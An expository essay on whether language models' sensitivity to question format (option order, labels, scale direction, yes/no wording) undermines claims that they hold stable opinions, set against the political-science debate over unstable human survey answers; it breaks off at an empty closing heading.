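# Format sensitivity as evidence for or against language models holding stable opinions

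## What format sensitivity is and what it might show

Format sensitivity is a change in a language model's answers when the form of a question changes but what is asked stays the same. Changes of form include reordering the options, relabeling them, using a different answer scale, or replacing a word in the instruction with a synonym. Researchers have found the effect in many kinds of task, including ordinary multiple-choice tests. It matters for the study of opinions because a common way to find out a model's political or moral views is to give it a survey written for people.

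In January 2024, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, the statement "sex outside marriage is usually immoral". The model agreed when asked for its "thoughts" on the statement and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test questionnaire. GPT-3.5 has long been superseded, but Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that answer form had some effect on all ten frontier models tested, though a very small one on the two from Google.

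Such a reversal may be evidence that the model has no opinion about sex outside marriage, or it may only be evidence about the questionnaire.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

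$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that at $T = 1$ a model puts 0.6 on "agree" and 0.4 on "disagree". At $T = 0.5$ the same scores give about 0.69 and 0.31, and as $T$ approaches zero nearly all the probability goes to "agree".

A separate step then picks the token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can get "agree" on one run and "disagree" on the next. Greedy decoding, which is what "temperature zero" means in practice, always takes the most probable token. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and the probabilities for the answer then depend on the reasoning that was sampled.

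Greedy decoding makes answers repeatable, but it hides how close the probabilities were. If "agree" has a probability of 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another, greedy decoding turns a two-point shift into a complete reversal. Röttger and colleagues ran their tests at temperature zero, so the case of "thoughts" and "view" could be a shift this small or a very large one. The choice of decoding method can also change a study's conclusion. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave several small models items from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. With sampling, one Mistral model's average answers, given after written reasoning, were about as close to the American averages as one Western country's are to another's. With greedy decoding, the same model's answers were further from the American averages than Iranians'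 answers are.

A model's stage of training also matters. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it is given, so it could fill in a questionnaire as a bishop or as a student radical, depending on what came before. Post-training then turns the base model into a chatbot that writes by default as one persona, a helpful character known as the Assistant. The two models can answer the same survey differently. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. On three of the four scales, the base model scored within the human range and the post-trained model scored below it.

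### Survey items

Most of these surveys use Likert items, which pair a statement or question with a graded set of answers, typically from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researcher converts the answers into numbers. Some scales have a midpoint for the undecided, but the Political Compass Test does not.

Chat models often respond to such items by explaining that an AI has no personal opinions, which leaves the researcher with nothing to score. Researchers usually deal with this through forced choice, instructing the model to pick one of the listed options and allowing no neutral answer. The instruction can be strange. When GPT-3.5 gave its two opposite answers on sex outside marriage, the prompt told it to choose "or I will lose my job". Forcing a choice can also create a preference where the model would otherwise have reported none. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan,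 Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated an earlier study of models' preferences between outcomes and found that its main results did not hold once the model could say it was indifferent.

Counterbalancing addresses a different problem, the effect of an option's position. The researcher asks the question with the options in both orders and averages the results. Suppose a model picks "agree" 80% of the time when "agree" comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The average, 65%, estimates the model's leaning with the effect of position cancelled out, and the 30-point difference measures that effect. Averaging removes only biases that reverse when the order does. If the model also has a preference for the word "agree" itself, that preference remains because it is present in both orders, so Huang's experiments also swap the answer words and the labels.

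### Four sources of variation

Two answers from one model can differ for at least four reasons, and studies that report "inconsistency" do not always say which one they measured.

A model's answers can vary by chance alone when the same prompt is sampled repeatedly. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, run five times at a temperature of 0.2, gave inconsistent answers on more than half the items of a subjective task, guessing which emoji belongs with a tweet, but were highly consistent on mathematics. Several emojis may fit a tweet about equally well, so this figure probably overstates how much chance matters for opinions. In Huang's data, which are more relevant to opinions, models rated how acceptable various courses of action were in 18 moral dilemmas, with 24 versions of the rating question and several repeats of each. In the median configuration, repeated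 sampling accounted for about 10% of the variation across versions, and the question's form accounted for the other 90%. Averaging repeated answers to the same version would therefore remove little of the disagreement between versions.

Very small changes of form can alter a model's answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes models whose answers to World Values Survey questions sometimes depended on whether "God" was capitalised or how "organisation" was spelled. These models also preferred the answer "somewhat important" to "moderately important". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' moral judgements.

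Deployment context is the larger task in which a question arises. Röttger and colleagues asked for the same opinions in the form of a blog post, a newspaper commentary and a reply to a podcast host. A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is also context, in a looser sense. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit that separated the effect of memory from chance. Before the US midterms, 160 people asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The two answers with memory off differ only by chance, so the difference between them serves as a baseline. The partisan slant of answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than that baseline, a small but detectable effect.

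Finally, the question itself may have changed, in which case we would hope for a different answer. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which six models gave their opinion on the statement that climate change is an important problem to address, and then on the same statement with "not" inserted. All six went from agreement to disagreement, most of them from near one end of the scale to near the other. The inserted word reversed the statement's meaning, so this change in answers is not format sensitivity.

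### When two questions are the same

Any conclusion drawn from format sensitivity assumes that the question stayed the same when its format changed, which is often open to dispute. The ten rewordings that Röttger and colleagues treat as equivalent include "What is your view", "How do you feel" and "How do you perceive". A person can think an inheritance tax is fair and still feel resentful about paying it. If "feel" refers to an emotional reaction, a model that answers that version differently has understood the question. On the other hand, *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) also treats "What do you think" and "How do you feel" as near-synonyms, and reports that models' judgements of posts by anonymous internet users stayed relatively stable across them. A difference between answers to the "thoughts" and "view" wordings is harder to explain this way, since under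 forced choice both require a verdict on the same four-point scale.

Pairs of opposite questions cause similar trouble, because answering "no" to both may be a contradiction for some pairs but makes sense for others. Someone who is neutral about a plan, for example, neither approves of it nor opposes it. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates a University College London study with a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Answering "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" looks like a contradiction. On comparable pairs of everyday dilemmas, the four models in the study showed a gap between "yes" and "no" of 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for people.

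Huang's main experiments swap "approve" for "oppose", but Huang calls the two only "intended complements" and concedes that forced answers cannot fully separate neutrality from inconsistency. But when asked to state a decision in their own words, the models committed to one side in 97.5% of responses, so they were rarely neutral. Their tendency to answer "no" also fell sharply when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", whereas a neutral respondent would decline both to approve and to oppose, whatever the labels.

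Translation can also change what a question means, which could explain why a model answers differently in another language. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French. Some models' scores differed between languages by much more than they varied between repeated runs. When the researchers compared the official Spanish version with the English one, they judged that ten of the 62 items had changed in meaning. Dropping those ten did not change the direction of any of the robust shifts between the two languages, so mistranslation is not the main cause.

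Changing a question's tense can matter more than changing its language. CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) repeated the same team's midterm audit a week after the vote, changing "Who should I vote for" to "Who should I have voted for". ChatGPT named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576 in the first audit. The small edit turns a request for advice that can still affect a vote into a request for comment on a finished election. The date and the sources ChatGPT cited had also changed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the increase came from the wording.

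No general rule settles such cases, but a rough test is whether a person with a settled view could sensibly give different answers to the two questions. They couldn't if the only difference is the capital letter in "God" or the order of the options, so a change of answer there counts as format sensitivity. The change of tense could justify a different answer, so a change there doesn't count. "Feel" is a borderline case, and evidence that rests on wordings like it deserves less weight.

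### What would count as a stable opinion

A stable opinion here means a disposition to favour one side of an issue that persists across different forms of the question and ordinary situations. A disposition is a fact about what something would do under a range of conditions, so a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. A single answer therefore can neither establish nor rule out a stable opinion. Ordinary situations exclude requests such as writing a debate speech for the other side, which people with firm views can also do.

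*Value Drifts* (2025) draws a similar distinction. It uses "stance" for the position a model takes in response to one prompt and "value" for the average probability of support, neutrality and opposition over many prompts on the topic. But the average doesn't show how much the model's stance depends on wording. A model that supports a policy in seven runs out of ten under every wording averages 70% support, and so does one that always supports it under seven wordings and always opposes it under three others. Only the first leans the same way however the question is worded, as persistence requires.

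This definition of an opinion does not require consciousness. Lopez-Sola and colleagues define "belief" in a similarly functional way. On their account, a model believes something to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps explain and predict its behaviour. They leave open whether this is belief in the full human sense. The definition of an opinion does not require sincerity either. A chatbot could consistently favour one side in everything it writes about rent control while telling anyone who asks that it has no opinions. The definition also leaves open what has the disposition. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list as candidates the base model, a single running conversation, and the model while it adopts a particular persona.

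Knowing public opinion accurately is also different from holding opinions. A model could reproduce the American averages on every survey item without favouring any side, as a good pollster could. Libovický's results show how large this difference can be. People's answers to different questions are correlated, so someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is also more likely to want mothers of young children at home. The Mistral model that came so close to the American averages got these correlations badly wrong. Its pattern of correlations differed from the American pattern much more than those of any two national populations in the comparison differed from each other.

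### Three accounts of where an answer comes from

One reading is that models have no opinions. On this reading, a model's answer comes from the associations of the particular words, labels and positions in the prompt, and chance decides close calls. No position on the issue carries over from one wording to the next, so an average of the answers over many wordings would describe only the effects of those wordings.

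Another possibility is that models express personas. In the version Lopez-Sola and colleagues summarise, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over characters, and post-training selects the Assistant from among them. On this view, context can still bring out a different character, and the model then answers according to that character's views.

The remaining interpretation is that models have real dispositions, but surveys measure them with error because the form of each question also influences the answer. Smolin and Wilder express this idea statistically by treating a degree of belief as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity inferred from many answers because any single answer reflects it only noisily.

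## How answers change when only the form changes

The three accounts differ on how easily a change in form should change an answer. If a model has no position on an issue, a synonym or a new order of options could be enough to reverse its answer. If it has a position, form should matter mainly where the model is close to undecided. So the size of the effects matters as much as their existence, and it ranges from almost nothing to complete reversal.

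### The Political Compass study of 2024

The experiments by Röttger and colleagues are the usual starting point, though newer models have replaced all ten that they tested. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions on subjects such as the economy, religion and sex. The answers place the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Of the twelve earlier papers that had given the test to a language model, ten forced the model to pick an option, and only three checked whether a different prompt changed the results.

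The researchers first let the models answer without choosing an option. Three of the four OpenAI models never chose one and the fourth did so once, while the most compliant model, from Mistral, chose one for 76% of the propositions. The researchers read 100 of the unusable answers. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, in 63 it argued for both sides, and in only six did it refuse to answer.

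Researchers asked models political questions and told them to choose an answer, using instructions of four strengths. The strongest included a warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, but GPT-4 hardly ever did, whatever the threat. The Llama 2 models obeyed a plain instruction but stopped answering once the prompt mentioned bad consequences.

To test wording, the team kept the two models that had complied most, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, and asked the question in ten different ways. They found 23 contradictions for GPT-3.5 and 14 for Mistral. The overall scores also changed. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on economics and −1.9 on social questions when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020.

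Even so, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. Random answers would be unlikely to produce the same quadrant ten times, but a fixed habit, such as a preference for "disagree", could. Röttger and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 stayed in this quadrant but moved well towards the centre when the researchers negated the propositions. Such a habit therefore probably explains part of its score.

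Finally, the team dropped the options and asked for free text that took a clear stance, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23 agreed under most multiple-choice wordings but disagreed under most free-text ones, and no proposition moved the other way. Separate changes of mind would be unlikely to all run in one direction, so the likelier cause is a general lean towards agreement in multiple choice or towards disagreement in free text. Answers also varied with the wording of the free-text prompts, and GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 propositions and Mistral on ten.

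### Positions and labels

Röttger and colleagues kept the options in one order, but Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner had already shuffled them in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023). They gave 43 models, the largest of them GPT-3 and GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. All the models showed a substantial bias involving the label "A", strongest in the small ones. The bias remained when "A" no longer stood first, so the letter itself had an effect. Once the researchers averaged over orderings, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options. The questions ask about things like the respondent's sex and health insurance, which a model does not have, so an even spread is less surprising than it would be for opinions.

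Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put each version of 62 World Values Survey questions to nine models 25 times. Every model chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first, with increases ranging from 5% to about twentyfold. Reversing the order of the options left the distribution of answers exactly the same on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, half for Llama 3.3 70B and none for the smallest Llama, though even one different answer out of 25 counted as a change. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that flipping the scale moved the mean answer of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a small model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is most of a step on a five-point scale.

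The order of the options still affects current models' answers, but the direction of the effect varies. In Huang's data, every Claude model with a sizeable position effect favoured the option printed last, while both Gemini models favoured the first. Changing the option labels could reverse a model's preference. A correction for position bias developed for one questionnaire may therefore increase the bias in another.

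### How counterbalancing can hide a position effect

The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which averages a model's answers over both orders of the options. It works when the answer depends partly on position and partly on content, but fails when it depends on position alone. Suppose a question asks whether a city should turn a car park into a garden. One model always picks the first option, so it chooses the garden 100% of the time when "garden" comes first and 0% when "car park" does, for an average of 50%. A second model is unaffected by the order and has no preference, so it chooses the garden half the time in each order and also averages 50%. Telling the two models apart requires the separate results for each order.

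Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this in models from the past year. They wrote 18 dilemmas, mostly about values at work and in daily life, and posed them in Korean to nine models. Each model gave 40 one-letter answers per dilemma, 20 for each order of the options. On one dilemma Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so its counterbalanced score was exactly 50%, the same as if it had no preference between the two sides. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped and chose the same side 93% of the time.

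The researchers summarised each model's commitment with an index,

$$E = \text{average over dilemmas of } 2\,|P - 0.5|$$

where $P$ is the counterbalanced share of answers for one side. The index is 1 for a model that always takes the same side of each dilemma and 0 for one that splits evenly on all of them. Three models looked uncommitted: Opus 4.8 at 0.34, Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.48 and DeepSeek V4 Flash at 0.06. They were also the three that most often kept to one letter. Won and colleagues call a dilemma position-locked if the more frequent letter is the same in both orders, and they counted 11 such dilemmas for Opus, nine for Sonnet and all 18 for DeepSeek.

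Some of these could be accidents. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would favour the same letter in both orders on about a third of the dilemmas. Opus and DeepSeek are clearly above that level, but Sonnet's nine are not. Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas correlates with the index at −0.986, but this is mostly arithmetic, because a locked dilemma adds almost nothing to the index.

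Rerunning the models under other conditions gives better evidence. Opus first answered through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds its own instructions. When the researchers sent the questions directly to the model, its locked share fell from 61% to 39% and its index rose from 0.34 to 0.66. Letting it reason reduced the locked share further, to 22%, and left the index about the same. DeepSeek first ran without reasoning. With reasoning enabled, its locked share fell from 100% to 22% and its index rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

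Won and colleagues claim that the low figures measured a preference for a letter, not that the later figures are the models' true values. They recommend that researchers publish the locked share next to any index of commitment and compare that share with the level expected by chance. A counterbalanced average far from 50% is less suspect, because a completely locked model could not produce it.

The even spread of answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found after averaging over option orders has the same problem. Models with no preference among the options could produce it, but so could models that chose by letter and ignored the content of the options.

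### The wording, direction and length of the scale

Khan and colleagues compared the effect of the answer scale with differences between real populations. They put 180 questions from international polls to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They varied whether the four-point scale ran from most to least or from least to most, and whether the model replied with an option's number or its text. For comparison, answers to the same questions varied between 15 countries with a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

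Both changes significantly altered the answers of all five models, and the shifts often exceeded 0.114. Reversing the scale could change which country a model appears to resemble most. The comparison may understate the effect, because the formula as printed multiplies each format's average by its share of the sample before subtracting. If each format makes up half the sample, the result is half the actual difference.

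The number of points on the scale had a smaller influence. In a second experiment, the same models used scales of four, five or six points to compare job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Scale length detectably affected the ratings on five of the six cultural dimensions, with average ratings differing by 0.04 to 0.09. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found effects of similar size when models scored texts. Changing the scale's range, its sign or whether it was continuous moved the scores by about a tenth of the scale, which put one text in five into a different category because many scores lay near a boundary.

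Rewording a scale seems to change chat models' answers less than reversing it does. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave five reworded scales and six orders of options to each of 1,235 questions from OpinionQA, a collection based on American opinion polls. They tested the base and instruction-trained versions of eight open-weight models. The base models were very unstable and sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question. Instruction training cut the variance of the answers by about half, and the trained models' answers were largely consistent across equivalent scales.

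Labels still caused problems for the trained models, which were more consistent when the order was random if the options had no labels. Kandlinger and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between a label and the option attached to it.

### Agreement and negation

People tend to agree with statements put to them in surveys. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models do the same, using questions about legal texts that have correct answers, such as whether a sentence is a definition. Five models first chose between two named options and then answered the same questions in yes/no form. In English, the yes/no form raised the number of answers against the first option by between 31% and 203%. GPT-4o went from 1,265 such answers to 2,145 out of 3,394. The models were therefore less inclined to agree when asked yes/no questions, the reverse of the human tendency.

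Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" whatever it means, but the counts for another version, "Do you disagree that ...?", support this poorly. In that version, "no" stands for the first option, which GPT-4o had chosen 2,129 times in the original format. A consistent model would therefore have said "no" 2,129 times, but GPT-4o said it 1,476 times. Braun treats this as an excess of "no" because it exceeds 1,265, the original count for the *other* option. All five models show the same shortfall. These figures fit better with a tendency to reject the proposition, whether that takes a "yes" or a "no". The first option also appeared first in the original format, which may have inflated its count.

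Huang's design can separate these possibilities because it varies the verb, the order of the answers and their labels independently. It measures how much more often a model endorses a course of action when doing so takes a "yes" than when it takes a "no". With "yes" listed first, the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off was −0.91, meaning the model endorsed the same action 91 percentage points less often when it had to say "yes" to do so. With "no" first, Huang's figures imply a difference of −0.49. Switching the order reverses the effect of position but not the effect of the word, so the average of the two differences, −0.70, is the effect of the word, and half the gap between them, −0.21, is the effect of position. Some of this model's answers could not be scored, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

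When "A" and "B" replaced "yes" and "no", Sonnet 4.5 showed no detectable preference for rejecting. Its apparent preference in the yes/no test had come from avoiding a word. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, showed the opposite pattern. Its difference in the ordinary yes/no test was only −0.08, but with neutral labels it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whether the question asked if it approved or if it opposed. This lean, which resembles the human habit of agreeing, depended on how Huang built the question pairs. When Huang fully reworded the questions instead of swapping one verb, the lean fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

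Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, later asked eight models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, about the morality of up to 105 short stories in six languages. The models leaned towards "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. The average difference on Huang's earlier measure was about −0.22, so the bias persists in the newest models but is much weaker than in Sonnet 4.5. The models also slightly preferred the option listed second and the option that repeated the question's evaluative word.

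The experiment also shows that some contradictions under negation come from the scoring. If someone asks "Do you not agree with what Finn did?", a person who disagrees can answer "yes" or "no" and mean the same thing. Huang and colleagues read each reply twice, once by its opening "yes" or "no" and once as a whole sentence. The two readings conflicted in 3% of replies to plain questions and in 31% of replies to negative ones. The judgments in the full sentences hardly changed, and across the stories they correlated at 0.94 with the judgments the models gave when they could answer in any sentence. Counting only the opening word after a negative question will therefore produce reversals that the rest of the reply contradicts.

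### Removing the neutral answer

Banning neutral answers can create apparent preferences, as Khan and colleagues' test with an indifference option showed. The size of the effect depends on the model and on which noncommittal option is removed. When Rupprecht and colleagues deleted "don't know" from the options, the distribution of answers stayed exactly the same on 76% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but on only 11% for the two smallest Llamas. Adding or deleting a middle option had more effect on most models, and Gemini's distribution stayed the same on 55% of questions. Part of that difference may be reasonable, because an undecided respondent should move to "neutral" when it becomes available. Such a change is therefore weaker evidence of format sensitivity than a change after the options are reordered.

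Pressure to choose can also come from text that the researcher did not write. When Won and colleagues sent their dilemmas directly to Opus 4.8, it declined to choose in 74 of 720 cases, objecting for example that a single letter would distort a judgment that depended on the situation. It never declined when they used the command-line program. To find out why, they added typical AI agent instructions to the direct requests. Refusals fell from 85 to none, and the model's choices shifted by an average of 17 percentage points. Sonnet 5 had not refused even without the instructions, but adding them shifted its choices by 13 points. Two studies could therefore ask the same model the same questions but put different amounts of pressure on it to choose.

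### Opinions compared with facts

Models also change their answers to factual questions when the form changes, so instability alone does not show that a model lacks a view. To measure how much worse the problem is for opinions, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, applied the same seven kinds of change to three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They defined consistency as the share of a question's versions that received its most common answer.

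| What changed | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Opinions were less stable under every kind of change, though the gap almost disappeared for synonyms. The models were much more sensitive to the appearance and position of the options than to word choice.

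The figures for option order need some caution. Kamal and colleagues say they tracked the correct answer when they reordered the options of factual questions. Opinion questions have no correct answer, and they do not explain how they matched the options for those. If they compared letters, a model that chose the same option in its new position would have counted as inconsistent. Without the option-order row, the averages are 0.91 for facts and 0.86 for opinions, so most of the instability in opinion answers would also appear in factual answers.

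Other work on paraphrase also finds moderate effects that vary by model. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, wrote 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each and allowed the answers "yes", "no" or "neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most consistent of the five models tested, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B changed their answers more often. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used about 8,000 questions on over 300 topics and found models relatively consistent across paraphrases, formats and translations. Röttger and colleagues found many contradictions partly because they counted one whenever a single answer among ten wordings differed from the rest.

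### Which current models are steady

In a few of the settings that Huang tested, models showed almost no form effects. A small average effect can have different causes, though, because form has little influence on a question that the model finds easy. Huang describes this with a formula for the probability that a model endorses an action under two opposite forms of a question:

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

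Here $\theta$ is the model's leaning, estimated from separate ratings on a scale from −1 to 1, $m$ is the pull of the form, and $s$ describes how gradually the answer changes from "no" to "yes" as the leaning grows. If the pull is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.1, a model with no leaning answers "yes" 88% of the time in one form and 12% in the other, which looks like a complete reversal. A model with a leaning of 0.8 answers "yes" more than 99% of the time in both forms. The pull is the same in both cases, but it noticeably changes the answers only when the model is undecided. In Huang's data, the gaps between forms are likewise wide on dilemmas where a model is nearly undecided and close to zero where it is not.

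Three models that looked steady turned out to differ. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so it could easily have been swayed, yet the estimated pull of the answer word was only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and its average effect was small despite a strong pull towards "no" and a weaker one towards the first option. Claude Opus 5 showed clear effects of word, position and label with reasoning off. At its maximum reasoning setting the effects were small, but its answers were so close to all or nothing that the formula could not establish how susceptible it was. Measuring that would require dilemmas on which Opus 5 is much less sure.

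## The same dispute about unstable answers from people

Political scientists faced this problem decades before language models existed. When they put the same question to the same people twice, many of the answers changed. Some researchers concluded that many respondents had no opinion to report, and others attributed the changes to the questions. A later theory was that people have reasons on both sides of most issues and base their answers on whichever reasons come to mind.

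People often change their answers when asked the same question again. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a survey that asked the same Americans about relations with Russia and the level of government services in January and June 1980. Answers were grouped into two sides, a middle position and "unsure". On each question, only about half the respondents gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

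### Converse: many respondents are guessing

The political scientist Philip Converse started the dispute in 1964 with an essay on a panel of people who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of them took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

Changes of mind did not explain this well. If opinions had been drifting, answers four years apart should have differed more than answers two years apart, but the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 answers did. Converse proposed instead that on any given issue, some people have a fixed view and always report it, while the rest have no view but answer anyway, out of politeness to the interviewer, and in effect pick at random. Such an answer is called a non-attitude.

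Converse tested this theory on the statement that government should leave things like electric power and housing to private businessmen. If the theory was right, anyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1958 and 1960 answers should be uncorrelated. Those who had not changed sides would be a mixture of people with real opinions and people who had guessed the same side twice, and the theory predicted a correlation of 0.47 for them. The observed correlations were 0.004 for people who had switched and 0.49 for those who had not. Converse concluded that fewer than a fifth of the electorate had a real opinion on the question. The theory fitted other issues less closely.

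Converse also argued that poorly worded questions did not explain the unstable answers. Respondents who had brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview answered the standard question about it much more consistently than the public as a whole, so the wording was evidently clear enough for people who cared about the issue.

### Achen: the questions are vague

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Achen's theory starts from an equation that psychologists had long used for test scores:

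$$\text{observed answer} = \text{true position} + \text{error}$$

The error is whatever pushes a particular answer away from the respondent's position. Someone moderately in favour of foreign aid may hesitate between "agree" and "not sure" and choose differently on different days, although their view of foreign aid has not changed. The size of the error determines the reliability of a question, which is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between respondents:

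$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true positions}}{\text{variance of observed answers}}$$

A reliability of 1 means the answers contain no error, while 0.5 means half the variation between people's answers is noise.

Achen estimated the error in Converse's questions and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. If unstable answers come from people without opinions, they should be concentrated among those who know and care little about politics, whereas vague questions should produce them in everyone. Achen found that respondents' characteristics hardly predicted how much error their answers contained.

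Achen names two assumptions behind these estimates that are probably false. The first is that the error is unrelated to the true position. A person who strongly agrees can be misrecorded only as agreeing less, so errors at the ends of the scale always point towards the middle. The second is that the amount of error stays constant between interviews. To check the first assumption, Achen merged the answer categories into three, which should have made the problem worse, and got almost the same results.

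A deeper objection is that the equation treats any part of an answer that doesn't repeat as error, whatever its source. A respondent who answers by tossing a coin each time also has a "true position" in this statistical sense, halfway between yes and no, and the coin tosses produce the error. Zaller and Feldman complain that nobody had explained what "measurement error" consisted of, even though it often makes up half or more of the variance in answers.

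### Zaller and Feldman: people have reasons on both sides

Zaller and Feldman argue that most people hold a mixture of "considerations", meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other. In their theory, people answer a survey question by calling a few of these to mind, partly by chance, and averaging them. They are more likely to recall considerations they have thought about recently. Converse and Achen, by contrast, both assume that a person who has an opinion has a single fixed one.

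One of their respondents, a teacher, strongly favoured more government spending in May 1987 because of a crisis in education. A month later the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention education. Different reasons had come to mind each time. Neither answer was a guess, and the teacher does not seem to have misunderstood the question.

Suppose that 80% of a person's considerations on an issue are liberal and that the person answers each time from one drawn at random. That person will give the liberal answer 80% of the time, and two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. An error theory in which a committed liberal answers wrongly 20% of the time predicts the same figures. Achen treats the other 20% of answers as mistakes about the respondent's position, while Zaller and Feldman treat them as part of it.

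Zaller and Feldman looked for these considerations in a survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. The questions covered job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Just after answering, half the respondents described what had gone through their minds. The other half discussed the main ideas in each question before answering it. About three quarters of the second group showed some sign of conflict on each issue, compared with between 36% and 49% of the first.

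People with more conflicted reasons also gave less stable answers. Among those who described their thoughts after answering the job question, 91% of those whose remarks all supported the same side took the same side in both interviews. Only half the people with evenly balanced remarks did, though there were just seven of them. Conflict between a person's remarks in May and those in June predicted unstable answers, but conflict within a single interview, oddly, predicted almost nothing, so people like the teacher may not notice that they are divided.

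The theory also explains why the surrounding questions affect people's answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. That rose to 73% when the survey first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The earlier question presumably made people think about fairness. If such effects work this way, they should be largest for people with mixed feelings, and Zaller and Feldman cite an experiment that found this. Among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it important, earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points, but they had no effect on other people's answers.

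If unstable answers come from consulting too few considerations, people who stop and think should answer more consistently, but this prediction failed. Less informed people who discussed the issue first were *less* consistent between interviews than those who didn't. Part of this may be an artefact, because only the half of the sample that didn't discuss the issue first had an explicit way to say that they had no interest in it. Many less informed people took that option, which removed the people most likely to guess from that half. Zaller and Feldman also consider a more awkward explanation, that analysing one's reasons brings an unrepresentative set of them to mind.

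### What asking ten times would reveal

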